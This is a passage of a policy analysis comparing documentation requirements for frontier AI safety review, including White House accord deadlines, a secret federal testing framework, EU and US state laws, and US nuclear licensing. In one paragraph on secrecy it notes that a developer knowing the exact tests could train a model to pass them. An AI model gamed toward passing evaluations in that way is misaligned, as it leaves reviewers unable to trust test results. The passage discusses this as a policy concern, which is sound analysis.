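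On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines, which cover four central goals of the accord, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews also have a January deadline.

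Under these deadlines, the companies will hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. None of the four deadlines covers the documents an auditor will receive. Auditors who want a design description, decision records and the unredacted safety case should therefore ask for them in the contract they sign in December, because a request made in February would depend on the company's goodwill.

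### The unpublished testing framework

Under a June 2026 executive order, the federal government also has a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but it has not published it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers.

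More than 25 organisations from the political left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy strengthens the largest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration has also declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

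In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official answered that companies understand what the framework requires. That may be true of companies that have read it, but it doesn't help developers that haven't, or outside reviewers who want to know what the government has already checked.

The framework's legal weight is disputed. The executive order specifies that the framework is not a licensing or permit requirement, but Hashim writes that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

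Security is the best argument for keeping parts of such a framework secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. These risks come much more from disclosing test questions and thresholds than from disclosing a list of required documents, so the government could publish the list and withhold the tests.

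### The regimes compared

In this table, "required" means the rule obliges a developer to write the item, and "partly" means it requires only some of the content. The entries for the FRONTIER Act refer to the July text.

| Regime | Design description | Scenarios with measures | Tradeoff analysis | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required (Annex IV, 2(b) and 2(c)) | Partly (Article 9(8)) | Partly (Annex IV, 2(b)) | Partly (Article 9(5), which requires an acceptable remaining risk) |
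| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Partly (Annex XI, section 2, point 3) | Partly (Annex XI, section 2, point 1) | Partly (Annex XI, section 1, 2(b), which covers reasons only) | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly (Measures 7.1 and 10.1) | Partly (Measures 2.2 and 4.1) | Absent | Required (Measure 7.2) |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Partly (§ 22757.12(a)(2)) | Absent | Partly (§ 22757.12(c)(2)) |
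| New York RAISE Act, as amended (General Business Law, article 44-B) | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Absent, but reviewers can read what exists (4(c)(1), 5(e)) | Partly (4(a)(2)(B)) | Absent | Partly (4(d)(1)(H) and (I)) |
| White House accord | Absent from the four deadlines | Absent from the four deadlines | Absent from the four deadlines | Absent from the four deadlines |
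| Federal testing framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| US nuclear licensing | Required (10 CFR 50.34(b)(2)) | Required (10 CFR 50.46(b), for loss of cooling water) | Partly (10 CFR 50.34(h)) | Required (10 CFR 50.34(b)) |

In most of the AI rules that call for thresholds, the thresholds are levels of a model's capability, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. These thresholds determine when safeguards are required, but not what the safeguards have to achieve, such as raising an alert within 60 seconds.

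AI rules neglect tradeoff analysis more than any other item, even though people want records of design decisions. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) summarises public comments, many of which called for developers to document their design choices, system controls, training data and test results for each version. The accounting firm PwC, which would do AI audits, asked for the system's architecture and configuration and the design of the controls at each stage. But the summary doesn't mention rejected alternatives.

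The rules also differ on how long developers must keep the documents. The EU requires ten years for a high-risk system's file, and the FRONTIER Act would require at least five after each verification assessment. Commenters to NTIA suggested periods ranging from three years to at least seven after a system's retirement. Someone investigating an accident needs the documents as they stood on the day it happened, so a developer should keep old versions as well as the latest one.

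### How nuclear licensing does it

US nuclear licensing has fuller documentation rules. A company that wants to run a reactor submits a safety analysis report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Federal rules require the report to describe the plant, state the limits on its operation and the basis for its design, and analyse the safety of its parts and of the plant as a whole.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes both a standard format for an applicant's safety analysis report and the plan its staff follow when reviewing it. Regulatory Guide 1.70 sets out a chapter structure that NRC staff will accept for the common type of reactor cooled by ordinary water. The guide isn't binding, so applicants may organize the report differently if it includes everything federal rules require. The *Standard Review Plan* (NUREG-0800) covers the same subjects. For each one, it lists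 what to examine, the criteria for accepting the design, the review steps, and the findings the reviewer should be able to reach. Applicants therefore know what reviewers will look for before they start writing, and the public can check whether reviewers followed the plan.

The chapter on accidents mostly describes scenarios and the responses to them. In one, a pipe carrying cooling water breaks while the reactor is running, and the emergency system must keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). The chapter gives the event, the conditions, the response and the limit, so an outside engineer can recalculate the temperature.

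Applicants can also depart from the review plan's acceptance criteria, but they have to identify each difference and explain why their alternative also satisfies the regulations. This gives reviewers a list of the unusual parts of a design, where they should probably spend the most time.

The NRC's licensing system is slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted an application of about 12,000 pages, and the NRC's review lasted from 2017 to 2020. Plant owners then update their safety reports at least every two years. In two years, the coding agent's company would make about 1,460 changes at its rate of two a day. Reactor physics is also far better understood than the behaviour of learned models, so the NRC can demand a calculated temperature, while a reviewer of an AI system would have to demand test results.

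### Whether a prescribed format helps

A prescribed format, in which every developer answers the same questions in the same order, lets a reviewer quickly compare two systems and see which answers are missing. Staufer and colleagues could count the gaps in agents' safety documentation only because they looked for the same information about each agent. A prescribed format also makes it harder for a developer to omit its weakest subject unnoticed, because it has to either leave a heading empty or write something that a reviewer can challenge.

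A single format could also save developers work. The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. Most have little to do with safety reviews, but a company serving the whole country could still end up describing one system in several ways. The revised FRONTIER Act would not prevent this, because states could keep stricter rules.

However, people who have to fill in a form tend to focus on completing it, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny criticised the assumption that meeting the regulations would make a plant safe. It also found that the industry and its regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to smaller failures, which are more likely. A required chapter on one kind of accident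 can draw attention away from the others.

A format can also become outdated or fit badly from the start. Designers of reactors cooled by molten salt or gas had to work out which parts of a guide for water-cooled plants applied to them, and the NRC eventually wrote separate guidance. AI changes much faster. A form written in 2024 might have devoted its main chapter to proving that a model was incapable of serious harm, but developers can largely no longer use that argument for newer models. NTIA also expects the appropriate documentation to vary with the type of system.

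These objections are stronger against rules that prescribe answers than against rules that prescribe questions. A rule could require developers to state which parts every action must pass through, what the system can reach, and what would make the safety argument false. Those questions would have suited the charity's agent in 2024 and would suit the coding agent now. A rule that fixed a classifier's acceptable miss rate, or required a classifier at all, would be more likely to become outdated.

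A standard format for AI documentation could allow exceptions, as the NRC's rule on departures does. A developer could omit or replace a section if it explained why its own approach addressed the same concern. This works only if the reviewer has the expertise to judge an unfamiliar argument and the authority to reject it. The NRC can refuse a licence, but an auditor hired under the White House accord will have whatever powers its contract gives it.
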